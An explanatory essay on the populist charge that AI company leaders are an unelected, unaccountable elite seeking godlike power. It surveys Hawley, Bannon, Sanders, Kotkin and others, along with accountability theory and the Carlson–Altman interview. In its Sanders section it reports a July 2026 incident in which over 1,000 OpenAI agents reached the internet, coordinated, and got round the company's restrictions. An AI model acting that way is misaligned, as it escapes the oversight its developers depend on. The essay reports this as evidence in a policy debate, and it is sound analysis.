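# The populist charge that AI company leaders are unaccountable elites seeking godlike power

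## AI companies, their leaders and the charge against them

A few companies, most of them American, train the world's most capable artificial intelligence systems. Their critics include broadcasters, writers and politicians, many of them on the American populist right. These critics say the companies' leaders are an unelected elite who answer to no one, seek godlike power and will use it to rule ordinary people. This accusation, the elite-power charge, draws on older complaints about large technology firms and overlaps with warnings from AI researchers and the companies themselves. For example, Anthropic told prospective investors in 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

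### The companies and who runs them

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time, so a company that falls far enough behind stops being one. Lawmakers need a definition that is easier to check. California's law SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large" frontier developer must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates. The fixed number of operations will probably become outdated as computing gets cheaper, and the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from 2027.

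As of late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public models. On 29 September the three companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary safety pact, along with Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, whose chief executive is Jensen Huang.

| Company | Who runs it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive |
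| Google DeepMind | Koray Kavukcuoglu, senior vice president, under Google's chief executive Sundar Pichai; Demis Hassabis is chair |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive |
| xAI | Elon Musk, who also heads the rocket company SpaceX |

The arrangement at Google is recent. In August 2026, Pichai and Hassabis told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis, a cofounder of DeepMind, was giving up daily management to work on the long-term future of AI. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Kavukcuoglu took over daily management without the title of chief executive. A company's best-known leader also does not always represent it at meetings. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) lists Greg Brockman for OpenAI at the White House meeting on the accord. Altman was giving a keynote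 speech at a company event that day.

### What makes a charge, or an outlet, populist

Political scientists disagree about what populism is, but many use the definition Mudde (2004) proposed in *The Populist Zeitgeist*. On this view, populism is an ideology that divides society into two uniform and hostile camps, "the pure people" and "the corrupt elite", and holds that politics should express the general will of the people. The University of Oslo explains that the two camps differ in moral status rather than, as in socialism, in economic position. So the complaint that Elon Musk is too rich becomes populist only when the speaker adds that Musk and others like him are corrupt and that decent people are united against them.

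Mudde contrasts populism with two opposites, elitism and pluralism. Elitists also divide society into a good camp and a bad one, but they consider the elite the moral camp and want it to govern. Pluralists see many groups who want different things, rather than two camps that each have a single will. Populists accuse AI leaders of elitism in this sense, of thinking that a few clever people know what is good for everyone. A pluralist might worry just as much about the power of a few companies without believing that the people are morally pure.

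Populism has so few ideas of its own that it combines easily with others, such as nationalism, socialism or ecology. Mudde finds it in the US People's Party of the late nineteenth century, the student left of 1968, the early Greens and the radical right of the 1990s. Populists need not distrust experts. Canada's Social Credit movement wanted the people to set the broad aims of policy and experts to work out the means. Populists of that kind will not accept an expert who alters the people's wishes, which may be why someone can admire an engineer's rockets but resent the opinions his chatbot expresses.

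People also use the word "populism" to denounce opponents. In 2017, Mudde and Rovira Kaltwasser acknowledged the complaint that it is a *Kampfbegriff*, or battle term, and answered it with a definition narrow enough to exclude some politicians. Calling the elite-power charge populist in their sense describes its form and leaves open whether it is true.

Mudde wrote about political parties and only remarked in a footnote that populist arguments were gaining ground in the media. If we extend his definition to broadcasting, an outlet is populist when it addresses its audience as the people and presents events as a struggle with an elite. *WarRoom* is a clear example. Its host, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, told Inskeep (2025), in *Steve Bannon says MAGA populism will win*, "We're populist." A huge audience, conservative views or rough questions to a chief executive do not make a programme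 populist. Mudde also warned that even committed populists do not talk that way all the time, so it is often safer to judge a particular broadcast than a whole channel.

### From "Big Tech" to "broligarchs"

Much of the charge's vocabulary came from the liberal side of American and British politics. After the 2016 US election, researchers and journalists studied how foreign governments and political consultants had used social media. Carole Cadwalladr of the *Guardian* helped expose Cambridge Analytica, a consultancy that had exploited Facebook users' data. Critics of "Big Tech" in those years complained about surveillance, disinformation and monopoly. Under President Biden, federal officials pursued antitrust cases against the largest firms. In November 2024, on WBUR's *Silicon Valley's reign over tech, money and politics*, Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations argued that the companies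 then came to see the government as a threat and moved towards the political right.

The word "broligarch" combines "bro" and "oligarch" and began as a joke. Prospect's *The rise of the broligarchy* (2025) traces "broligarchy" to surfers of the early 2000s, who used it for a small group of locals controlling a surf spot. The earliest written example in the Wordorigins entry *broligarchy* (2024) is a Twitter post from December 2009, and an Urban Dictionary contributor applied the word to a game of beer pong in 2011. By May 2018 a Twitter user was calling Musk a "Broligarch". The word reached the mainstream press on 20 July 2024, when Cadwalladr wrote in the *Guardian* about technology investors courting Donald Trump, who had just chosen J. D. Vance as his running mate.

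Trump's victory in November 2024 made the word "broligarch" common. Musk had paid for much of the campaign's work in the swing states, and Trump then gave him a role in cutting the federal government. Cadwalladr wrote in an essay that month, which she later republished in *How to Survive the Broligarchy*, that the public had had eight years to hold Silicon Valley to account and had failed. By the end of December, Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024) had an entry defining a "broligarch" as a very rich man in digital technology who has political influence.

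In January 2025 Biden warned in his farewell speech that "an oligarchy is taking shape in America", and Bannon was using the same word on his programme. At the inauguration days later, Musk, Zuckerberg, Pichai and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had the seats nearest the president, which usually go to family, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *How to Survive the "Broligarchy"*. In February Prospect, which also counted Altman among the technology leaders showing their support, explained "broligarchy" as a term for their "unelected power".

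AI was a small part of the liberal complaint at first. People could object to the money, platforms and access to a president that the broligarchs had in 2024 without believing in superintelligence. By May 2026 Cadwalladr was telling DW's *Inside the Broligarchy* (2026) that technology magnates were working with Trump and using AI to target political messages and sway elections. The liberal and populist complaints still target slightly different people. A broligarch is by definition close to power, and in Cadwalladr's use close to Trump. But Basu describes Amodei, who has called for slower development of frontier AI, as a "MAGA bogeyman", a villain to Trump's own movement.

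### Four claims

The elite-power charge contains four claims:

1. No one elected these leaders.
2. No one can stop them.
3. They are trying to build a machine with godlike power.
4. They will rule ordinary people with it.

A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others, though speakers often combine them and a listener who grants one can feel committed to all. A voter can resent that nobody chose Sam Altman and still trust that a court or a legislature could shut OpenAI down. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, told WBUR that technology companies had made an unaccountable grab for power, but her examples were algorithms, spyware and lobbying rather than a godlike machine. A researcher who fears misalignment, meaning that an AI system pursues something other than what its makers intend, can expect a godlike machine and deny that anyone, including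 its makers, will use it to rule. Bannon, who says that Silicon Valley's oligarchs do not believe in self-government, told Inskeep in the same interview that they "are broken right now".

The claim that AI company leaders are unelected is true, but it carries almost no weight on its own because no private executive is elected. Few people mind that the head of a supermarket chain is unelected, because customers can shop elsewhere and the company is subject to the same laws as others. We insist on elections for people who hold power that others cannot escape, such as the power to tax or to imprison. If AI leaders are gaining that kind of power and nothing else restrains them, it matters a great deal that no one elected them. Otherwise, the complaint describes ordinary business. The argument therefore depends on the other three claims.

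### Three meanings of "godlike power"

"Godlike power" can mean what a machine is able to do. In this sense the phrase is a vivid name for superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost all mental work. Talk of this kind is common inside the companies. Pichai and Hassabis, in their messages to staff, gave an example: Hassabis has described humanity as standing in the foothills of "the singularity", a hypothetical point after which machines drive change faster than people can follow. That is a forecast about technology, and it contains no plan to govern anyone. (Official American usage now muddies the term. On the day of the accord Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" wherever they had written "AI", so the phrase in a government document may refer to quite modest software.)

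"Godlike power" can also mean the control that an AI's owners gain over other people. A capable machine would give them that control only under three conditions, each open to dispute. The machine would have to obey its owners. Few others could have a comparable machine, because rivals would cancel the advantage. The owners would also need a way to turn the machine's output into control over jobs, information, weapons or officials, and courts and armies would have to fail to stop them.

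The phrase can also refer to moral authority over users. Many people ask chatbots for advice, including about right and wrong, and a small number of employees decide how the chatbots should answer. This power is more like a priest's or an oracle's than a king's. This meaning is the closest to Mudde's elitism, because the worry is that a self-appointed moral elite will do the people's thinking for them.

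Someone may expect a superintelligent machine but reject the claim about control because they think many competing companies and governments will have one. Someone else may think superintelligence is a fantasy but still believe that the owners of today's systems have too much control over what the public reads. A religious critic may object to a company's moral authority over children who use its chatbot but doubt that the company could ever rule a country.

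### Accountability

The claim that no one can stop AI leaders is mostly about accountability, a word that people also use loosely for good conduct. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which we praise in officials and organisations, from accountability as a mechanism through which others can call them to account. A chief executive may have the virtue even where the mechanism is missing. Critics who call AI leaders unaccountable sometimes mean that the leaders are irresponsible, and sometimes that nobody could do anything about it if they were.

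Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a mechanism whose parts can be checked. An actor, which can be a person or an organisation, must explain and defend its conduct to a forum. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences if the judgment is bad. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences because without it the actor is merely volunteering information. Openness is not enough for the same reason, since a company can publish hundreds of pages about its safety work without any particular body having the task of judging them.

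Bovens mentions journalists as a forum, so it need not be a court or a parliament. He also counts having to explain oneself before television cameras as an informal consequence. On that reading, a hostile interview can be a modest form of accountability, as long as the executive feels obliged to appear and answer questions.

A dispute in Brazil shows how a technology owner can be held to account. According to Schaake on WBUR, a judge investigating an attempt to overturn an election ordered Musk's social network X to take down certain accounts. Musk called this censorship and refused. When Brazil blocked X, he encouraged people to reach it through Starlink, his satellite company. The court froze his companies' assets, and Musk complied. Schaake took this as evidence that some executives think the law doesn't apply to them. Segal drew nearly the opposite lesson, that governments would learn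 to keep leverage over such companies, for instance by requiring them to have local offices with staff the police can arrest. Both readings are fair, but Musk was accountable in Brazil by Bovens's definition, so the claim that "no one can stop them" was false there.

Bovens wrote about public bodies, and his scheme fits companies imperfectly. A chief executive answers first to a board and to shareholders, whose power depends on who holds the votes. Bovens's "problem of many hands" applies directly to companies, because outsiders often cannot tell who inside an organisation made a decision. Google's division of roles among Kavukcuoglu, Hassabis and Pichai would make this somewhat difficult.

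He also accepts that actors can take on the obligation themselves, as with voluntary audits. The White House accord is of this type. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported Zuckerberg as saying that the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls. These include outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It is doubtful whether companies would face consequences for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing", while Basu called its reference to future laws "vague". California's SB 53, by contrast, sets civil penalties for companies that break its rules.

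Accountability in this sense means answering for conduct after the fact, although the prospect of having to answer also affects decisions beforehand. Bovens treats control as a wider concept that includes orders and regulations directing conduct in advance. Accountability after the fact is enough for most corporate misconduct. But someone who believes that one machine could put its owners beyond the reach of every court has reason to demand control before anyone builds it, because afterward no forum would have any power over them.

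## The populist case that an unelected class is building AI to rule everyone else

Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, gave one of the fullest statements of the charge that AI leaders are an unaccountable elite seeking power on 4 September 2025, at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. The same day, President Trump held a dinner for two dozen technology leaders. According to WORLD's *The right's looming war over AI*, Zuckerberg sat next to the president and Altman thanked him for being "such a pro-business, pro-innovation president". Hawley was therefore arguing with part of his own movement as well as with Silicon Valley.

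### The common man's worth and liberty

Hawley begins by claiming that the American republic depends on the worth and liberty of the "common man". He argues that transhumanism, the belief that technology should free people from the limits of the body and even from death, denies the common man's worth, and that AI threatens the common man's liberty. If both are true, Americans will have to choose between their republic and the "transhumanist revolution".

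To defend the common man's worth, Hawley tells the story of Gilgamesh, the Mesopotamian king who searches for a plant that restores youth, loses it to a serpent and goes home mortal. Hawley draws the moral that people are creatures, not gods, and that contempt for human frailty turns into contempt for most human beings. He quotes the biologist Julian Huxley, who wrote in 1957 that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings". Hawley thinks the words "a few of us" reveal the transhumanist creed, in which an elite will direct human evolution and farmers and construction workers, who live by their bodies, will have no place in the result. He concludes that transhumanists despise the common man because "they want to rule in his place".

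I would not put much weight on Huxley, who died in 1975, because Hawley names no living AI executive who shares Huxley's views. Hawley says many people in the industry quietly believe AI will reinvent human existence. That may well be true, but his audience has to take it on trust.

Hawley argues that every innovation of the past twenty years has moved power in one direction, "from us to them", and this argument about liberty doesn't depend on Huxley or immortality. Phones and social networks record what people do, and the companies profit from that knowledge and decide who may speak. AI would also let them replace workers. Hawley says 3.5 million truck drivers will lose their jobs almost at once when vehicles drive themselves, and he expects workers in factories, banks and fast-food restaurants to follow. Ultimately, he foresees a "caste system" in which genetically modified people rule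 everyone else. He doesn't explain how AI would lead to genetically modified rulers.

Hawley argues that losing a job means losing liberty because a man without work cannot support a family or enjoy any independence. Amodei, one of the men Hawley is attacking, has given a more political reason, which supplies a step Hawley's argument needs. Jon Stokes quotes him in Blaze Media's *Silicon Rebellion* as saying that democracy's balance of power depends on ordinary people having leverage, which they have because they create economic value.

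Hawley's main evidence on jobs also comes from the AI executives he asks his listeners to distrust. He cites an unnamed chief executive who predicted that half of entry-level white-collar jobs could disappear within five years. Stokes, who cofounded an AI startup, attributes a forecast of this kind to Amodei and points out that it is also a sales pitch to investors, because it implies that Anthropic's potential market is all human labour. Relying on such forecasts isn't absurd, since self-interested people can be right, but they are not independent evidence.

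Hawley also says that AI is fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe". I think this is the best version of his case, because it doesn't require proof of a plot. In this version, power will go to the owners of the machines by default, whether or not they seek godlike power, unless the law directs it elsewhere. Hawley says explicitly that this is only one possible future.

Hawley's conclusion is theological. Since there is only one God, he says, "we allow no man or class of men to rule over us". On this view, nobody stands above other people as God does, so nobody has a natural right to govern them. A secular democrat can reach the same conclusion from the premise that people are equals. But Hawley's premise also rules out trying to become a god, which the premise of equality does not.

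He proposes four kinds of remedy:

- Congress should reserve most jobs for humans. Only people should drive, enter into contracts, advise on critical medical treatment or act as legal agents.
- Americans should have property rights in their data and be able to sue companies that take it. Congress should also repeal Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what users post.
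- Companies should report each time they replace a worker with a machine, the government should inspect all frontier systems, and chatbots should meet strict standards for children.
- States should remain free to regulate AI while Congress decides what to do.

Hawley (2026) drops almost all mention of transhumanism from the version he published in June, *AI Will Control Us If We Do Not Control It*. It begins in Festus, a Missouri city of about 14,000 people, where hundreds of residents questioned a plan for a $6 billion AI data centre. The council approved the plan, and a few weeks later voters removed every incumbent council member who was up for re-election. Hawley concludes that AI is a question of self-government and that Big Tech wants "technocratic oligarchy". He writes, "A country governed by experts is not a republic," which is a harder line on experts than some populists take.

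Festus shows that voters can punish officials, but they had no vote over the developer. Hawley has better evidence of the companies' power over Congress. His GUARD Act, which would impose criminal penalties on firms whose chatbots solicit children sexually or coach them towards self-harm, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee 22–0 in April 2026. The full Senate has not voted on it, which he blames on pressure from technology companies. He may be right, although bills stall in the Senate for many reasons. The companies also lose sometimes. In his 2025 speech, Hawley boasted that the Senate had killed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, which he said conservatives had pursued "in the name of Big Tech".

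### Eternal life, money and power

Steve Bannon focuses more than Hawley does on the builders' motives. On *WarRoom* in mid-2025, in remarks that Salon reported, he named Amodei, Musk and Altman among "the four horsemen of the apocalypse". He said the most irresponsible people alive were carrying out the most radical change in human history, partly in pursuit of eternal life and partly for "money and power". Joe Allen, who wrote a book on transhumanism, told Salon that Bannon does not mean the horsemen literally. But Allen thinks Bannon speaks more literally than he himself would in calling transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit.

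Bannon told Stokes at the end of 2025 that building AI is blasphemy because the Holy Spirit makes people in the image of God, and men are now trying to do the same work. "We are summoning the demon," he said. Musk used nearly the same words in 2014 to warn about AI. The most frightening lines in the populist case often came from executives first.

The populist charge combines two fears. Bannon asks "Who controls the country?" and answers that the "tech bros" do, which expresses a fear of owners who hold on to power. Calling AI a demon expresses a fear that its makers will be unable to control it, in which case they couldn't use it to rule anybody. Bannon could coherently say that the owners will rule for a while and then lose control, and that either stage is intolerable. But the two stages call for different evidence, and he moves between them without saying so.

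In a November 2025 broadcast, transcribed in Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as "boy geniuses"* (2025), Bannon ridiculed the idea of a "new aristocracy" for Trump's movement and called its members "completely and totally incompetent" outside a narrow area of technology. People that incompetent seem more likely to cause a disaster than to run a successful tyranny. This part of Bannon's case therefore supports a fear of accidents and misalignment better than it supports the claim that AI leaders will rule.

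Rachel Bovard, a conservative policy activist who also spoke at the 2025 conference, worries about moral authority. She compared transhumanism to the serpent's promise in Genesis that Adam and Eve would be "as gods". She told Stokes that AI is welcome as a tool that supplements human flourishing. But she doesn't want the investor Peter Thiel at the head of her coalition, because he does not share her values.

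Stokes does not believe in superintelligence, and compares talk of demons to ghost stories round a campfire. Yet he makes what may be the best-documented version of the complaint about moral authority. AI companies finish training a chatbot partly by having people rate its answers. In its paper on InstructGPT, an early system of this kind, OpenAI acknowledged that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the company's raters and researchers, rather than to human values in general. Stokes concludes that a few unelected people are settling ancient moral questions for billions of users. His central point does not depend on superintelligence or a secret plan, though he also speculates about these people's ages and beliefs.

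### Barons, serfs and bailouts

Bannon also has an economic argument, which he calls "techno-feudalism". In *Bannon Talks Techno-Feudalism*, Livingston finds the idea in a July 2024 interview with Bannon and argues that Bannon took it from Yanis Varoufakis, a left-wing economist and former Greek finance minister. In Varoufakis's account, a few digital platforms have replaced open markets, and their owners collect rent from everyone who has to use them, as feudal lords did from the people on their land.

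Joel Kotkin, an American writer on cities and class, makes a version of this case in spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026). He starts with a dinner that Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, had with technology executives. Kotkin says the executives were the real powers in the room, although the press saw them as paying homage to the politicians. He compares Trump to King John facing the barons at Runnymede, but without the prospect of a Magna Carta. His evidence is that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada, and that the big firms dominate the flow of information and have a strong influence on young people. He thinks AI will strengthen them because most AI companies depend on the older giants, which have other income to sustain them when the stock bubble bursts.

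The comparison with countries is weaker than it sounds. A company's market value is what investors would pay today for all its future profits, while a country's GDP is one year's output. Italy also has courts and police. Kotkin's points about information and dependence are stronger.

Kotkin also calls Trump "clearly cowed" and says that light supervision of AI suits most of the oligarchs. But a month earlier, in mid-September, Amodei had published an essay promising to rein in Anthropic's most advanced development and asking for rules on transparency and outside audits, and Altman and Musk had endorsed it. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026) reports that Trump dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as "a hoax". A cowed president would presumably have given the executives what they asked for. Kotkin could answer that they never really wanted regulation, but then almost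 anything Trump did would confirm his theory.

Kotkin disagrees with the critics of "broligarchs" about which party the elite belongs to. He reports that employees of leading AI firms had given about $2 million to Democrats by that point in 2026, almost ten times what they gave to Republicans. A former business lobbyist told him that their bosses go along because they "fear their employees". If that's right, the bosses answer to their employees, which counts against the claim that no one can stop them.

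Bannon's complaint about money is more specific. He said in September 2026 that the companies want "to socialize all the risk" and keep the gains. He had described their method earlier in *An Interview with Steve Bannon*, published by The Harvard Salient, a conservative student magazine. In his account, the "oligarchs" warn that China is ahead in AI. They then argue that they need to be huge, that the government must not break them up, as Lina Khan, President Biden's chief antitrust regulator, might have done, and that the public must supply a $500 billion bailout. Bannon thinks the companies are exploiting the danger from China, but he doesn't dismiss it, which is why he calls the situation "horrible".

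His remedies are drastic and do not fit together well. He treats the China argument as an excuse for avoiding a break-up, wants Trump to use executive power against AI risks, and has called for the government to nationalise SpaceX. Breaking up a company spreads its power among several owners, while nationalising it hands that power to the president, so someone worried mainly about concentrated power should not treat the two as versions of the same remedy.

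On the left, Jim Hightower, a veteran Texas populist, also uses the language of feudalism. Hightower (2026) begins *Big Tech Is Building a New Feudalism* with data centres that officials quietly approve and that take farmland, water and electricity from the people nearby. He says they exist so that Musk and Bezos can replace workers with "super-intelligent bots", and that AI is the key to a "feudal, fascist, technocratic, rule over the rest of us". The local grievance is real, though critics often exaggerate the water use. All American data centres together account for roughly 0.2 per cent of national freshwater consumption, according to Stokes, who grants that their use can matter in a particular place. Hightower doesn't explain how noisy data centres that use a lot of electricity would lead to fascism.

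### Sanders and the ban on superintelligence

Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, plans to turn the left's version into legislation. He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, said in his Senate office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that they wanted to stop "AI oligarchs" from building machines that humans cannot control. Sanders added that the future of humanity cannot be left to "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs".

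His evidence is more recent and concrete than Hawley's. In July 2026 more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own, exchanged tens of thousands of messages and worked together to get round the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders and Casar also cite promises by Meta and OpenAI to stop development if a system became too dangerous to operate safely, and by Anthropic to pause if the technology advanced faster than its safeguards. The two sponsors say none of the companies has taken meaningful steps to keep these promises.

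The July incident is good evidence that a leading company can lose control of its systems, but not that its owners will use such systems to rule, since nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to do what they did. Sanders's examples are of people who don't control their own systems, though his word "oligarchs" suggests people with the power to rule.

A similar point applies to the statements Sanders collected earlier in the year. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from his Senate office, cites Hassabis as saying he would support a pause if other countries and companies also paused, and Amodei as favouring an attempt to slow down on similar terms. If they meant it, they are caught in a competition that none of them can leave alone. That weakens the claim that they are a class with a common plan, but it strengthens the case for a law, which could bind all the American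 companies at once.

Sanders and Casar released the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban two kinds of AI. The first is AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, which is a much lower bar than superintelligence in the usual sense. The second is AI capable of planning and carrying out "the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

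The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department has set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face the "corporate death penalty", meaning dissolution. The United States would seek international agreements to prevent superintelligence anywhere.

Some employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. Fortune's *It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer speaking for himself, who thinks an existential catastrophe is the most likely outcome on the current path. The bill has little chance in a Republican Congress, and not all of the industry's critics support it. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that the country may need a temporary pause, perhaps of several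 years, and certainly needs an AI agency, but he rejects a permanent, unilateral ban.

### Where left and right part

Sanders and Bannon appeared on the same stage in Washington on 15 September 2026, eight days before the bill's release. The event was the "Pro-Human Assembly", organised by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. Guests included the economist Daron Acemoglu and parents who said chatbots had misled their children, who later killed themselves. Sanders told the audience that a handful of the world's richest people had made virtually all the decisions about AI. Bannon spoke next and praised Sanders's summary of the risk. He added that Americans would no longer be "supplicants to the oligarchs", according to *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit* (Curi, 2026).

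They agree about who holds the power, and both oppose the spread of data centres. But the five main versions of the charge make different claims:

| Speaker | No one elected them | No one can stop them | They are building a godlike machine | They will rule ordinary people | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley | Yes | Not yet; the law still can | He says they want to be gods themselves | Yes | Job forecasts, data collection, harm to children |
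| Bannon | Yes | He wavers | Yes | Yes | The builders' own statements |
| Kotkin | Yes | Nearly | His case doesn't need it | They largely do already | Market values, control of information |
| Sanders | Yes | Not yet; Congress can | Yes | Perhaps, unless the machine escapes them | The OpenAI incident, unkept promises |
| Hightower | Yes | Not yet | In passing | Yes | Data centres |

Only Kotkin comes close to saying that the companies are already beyond anyone's control. The politicians can't say so, because they are asking for laws, which would be pointless against people nobody could stop. They warn instead that the time to act is running out. Hawley writes that the public should make the choice now, "while it is still ours to make". Bannon told Stokes that some things can be unwound but "You can't unwind this", though he too demands that someone stop it.

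The populists disagree about remedies. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon told the assembly that legislation would be enormously complicated and slow, and that he would rather have Trump use executive power. Sanders wants a treaty with China to pause advanced AI. Bannon wants to "quarantine" the whole industry from the Chinese Communist Party, denying China chips and American technology, before turning to rules at home. These plans are hard to combine, since a treaty requires Beijing's cooperation and a technological blockade makes that less likely. The populists also differ on ownership. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill that would impose a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies and put the proceeds in a public wealth fund. Hawley doubts that money can make up for lost work, and writes that paying a man to do nothing deepens his problem.

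Loyalty to Trump leaves the right's populists attacking the AI companies while saying little about the president who has sheltered them. Sanders told the assembly that Trump's "ignorance" about AI was "truly embarrassing", while Bannon said only that he and Sanders had quite different opinions of the president. Bannon's preferred remedy depended on Trump, who had rejected new federal rules on AI the day before. According to an account on the website of American Compass, a populist think tank that hosted Hawley in 2026, he too was careful not to criticise the president, though his remarks amounted to an indictment of Vice President Vance's ties to Silicon Valley investors.

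Religion divides them less neatly. Hightower recommends Pope Leo's letter on AI to his readers, while Sanders's case doesn't depend on theology. On the right, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller called AI developers "apostates to our faith" at the 2025 conference, according to *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*. The difference would matter most if a superintelligent system were safe and publicly owned. Much of the left's complaint about oligarchs would then lose its force, but Bannon would still think that men had tried to do God's work.

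### The free-market objection

Others on the right see the populist case as an attack on progress. The economic writer James Pethokoukis replied to Hawley the day after the speech in *Luddite's lament* (Pethokoukis, 2025). He recalls that in 2019 Hawley complained that American innovation had shrunk to phones and social media, and called for a return to curing diseases and reaching the stars. Pethokoukis says the industry has since restored American spaceflight, produced a pandemic vaccine and built AI that may help with cures, and that Hawley now objects to this progress too.

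This is a fair criticism of Hawley's consistency, but it doesn't answer the argument about power, because a machine could cure diseases and still give its owners too much control over everyone else.

Nick Gillespie, an editor at the libertarian magazine *Reason*, objects that a free society neither stops innovation, as conservatives want, nor steers it towards a few approved ends, as progressives want. Hawley's list of jobs for humans only is easy to criticise. If self-driving lorries turned out to be safer, his rule would preserve drivers' jobs, but some people would die in crashes that could have been avoided.

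Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) attacks the Sanders bill for also outlawing any system with a "precursor" characteristic, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. One of the six characteristics the bill lists is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors' own press release said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI", so by their account the bill would forbid systems already in use. A person could break the law by possessing or funding such a system, and the criminal penalties cover recklessness as well as intent.

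The sponsors may not mind if the ban on precursors covers current systems, since they want to pause advanced development anyway. But the ban would outlast the pause, which would end once the new rules were in place. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" aimed only at AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought it might attract some Republicans.

Bannon replies to the free-marketeers that the market they are defending isn't free. "I'm a capitalist," he said in a podcast that AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* describes. "This is not capitalism. This is corporatism and crony capitalism." The strength of this reply depends on how much the companies rely on public favours. Where they receive subsidies, guarantees or protection from antitrust law, a libertarian ought to agree with him. But the remedy would then be to withdraw the favours, which is much less than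 Bannon or Sanders wants. Hawley replies that although automation in one trade may open opportunities in another, the people who lose their jobs can't easily move to a new industry or a new city.

Stokes suggests limiting the oligarchs' power in a different way, by spreading the technology. Independent programmers and small firms want models that anyone can run and modify on their own computers, and he fears that the large laboratories will use safety rules to keep such rivals out. By this reasoning, a ban on possessing advanced systems would hurt small developers as well as billionaires. This is a strong reply to people who mainly fear the owners, but it does little to reassure those who, like Sanders, fear that the machines will escape, because every additional owner is another person who might lose control of one.

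## Hostile interviews with AI chief executives

Tucker Carlson, a former Fox News host who now has his own show, put much of the same charge to Sam Altman in a face-to-face interview released on 10 September 2025, six days after Hawley's speech. The interview lasts nearly an hour, and The Singju Post published a transcript. Carlson asked about jobs, war and surveillance, but he kept returning to where ChatGPT's moral standards come from, who chose them and what gave those people the right to choose.

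Carlson's questions were hostile, but the tone was polite. He said several times that he was not attacking Altman, who sometimes asked for Carlson's opinion in return. Carlson told Altman that "everybody else outside the building" was terrified that AI would become a means of totalitarian control, which puts the public on one side and OpenAI on the other. That comes close to populism in Mudde's sense, though for long stretches the two men were arguing about theology.

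### Why the Gospel of John and not the Marquis de Sade?

Carlson began by asking whether ChatGPT is alive. Altman said no, because it does nothing until someone asks it to. Carlson thought it had "the spark of life" and said some people already worship it. Altman, who called himself a tech nerd, said nothing about it felt divine to him. Carlson then asked about Altman's own religion. Altman said he is Jewish, doesn't read the Bible literally and believes in something bigger than physics can explain. He answered "Not really, no" when Carlson asked whether that force, or any other beyond people, had ever communicated with him.

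Carlson used these answers later. Put in order, his argument goes like this:

1. AI is on course to have more power than people, which would give Altman more power than anyone alive.
2. Every decision is a moral decision, and a machine that people consult in daily life will influence those decisions.
3. The machine learns from books that contradict one another, so somebody has to choose between them.
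4. Until about 1945, people who wrote moral codes always appealed to a higher power.
5. Altman hears from no higher power, so the assumptions he grew up with will spread to billions of people.

Altman rejected the claim about power, saying that AI now seems likely to make everybody more capable. He responded to the point about contradictory books by explaining that OpenAI trains ChatGPT in two stages. A base model learns from as much human writing as possible, good and bad, and the company then teaches it which questions to answer and how. Carlson asked what criteria OpenAI uses to prefer the Gospel of John to the Marquis de Sade. Altman said the company had consulted hundreds of moral philosophers and other people who study the ethics of technology, and "at the end we had to make some decisions".

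Carlson's history is wrong. Jeremy Bentham, for one, worked out a moral system in the eighteenth century without relying on God. But Carlson's question doesn't depend on the history, because a listener of any religion or none can ask why one company's preferences should reach billions of people.

Altman replied that ChatGPT shouldn't reflect his own preferences. He said it allows plenty of things he disagrees with and ought to reflect something like a "weighted average" of humanity's moral views. This was something like the populists' general will, but Carlson objected to it. He said that humanity's preferences are very different from those of the average Middle American, and asked whether Altman would be comfortable with an AI that opposed gay marriage, as most Africans do. Carlson had Americans in mind, and they would be outnumbered in a worldwide average.

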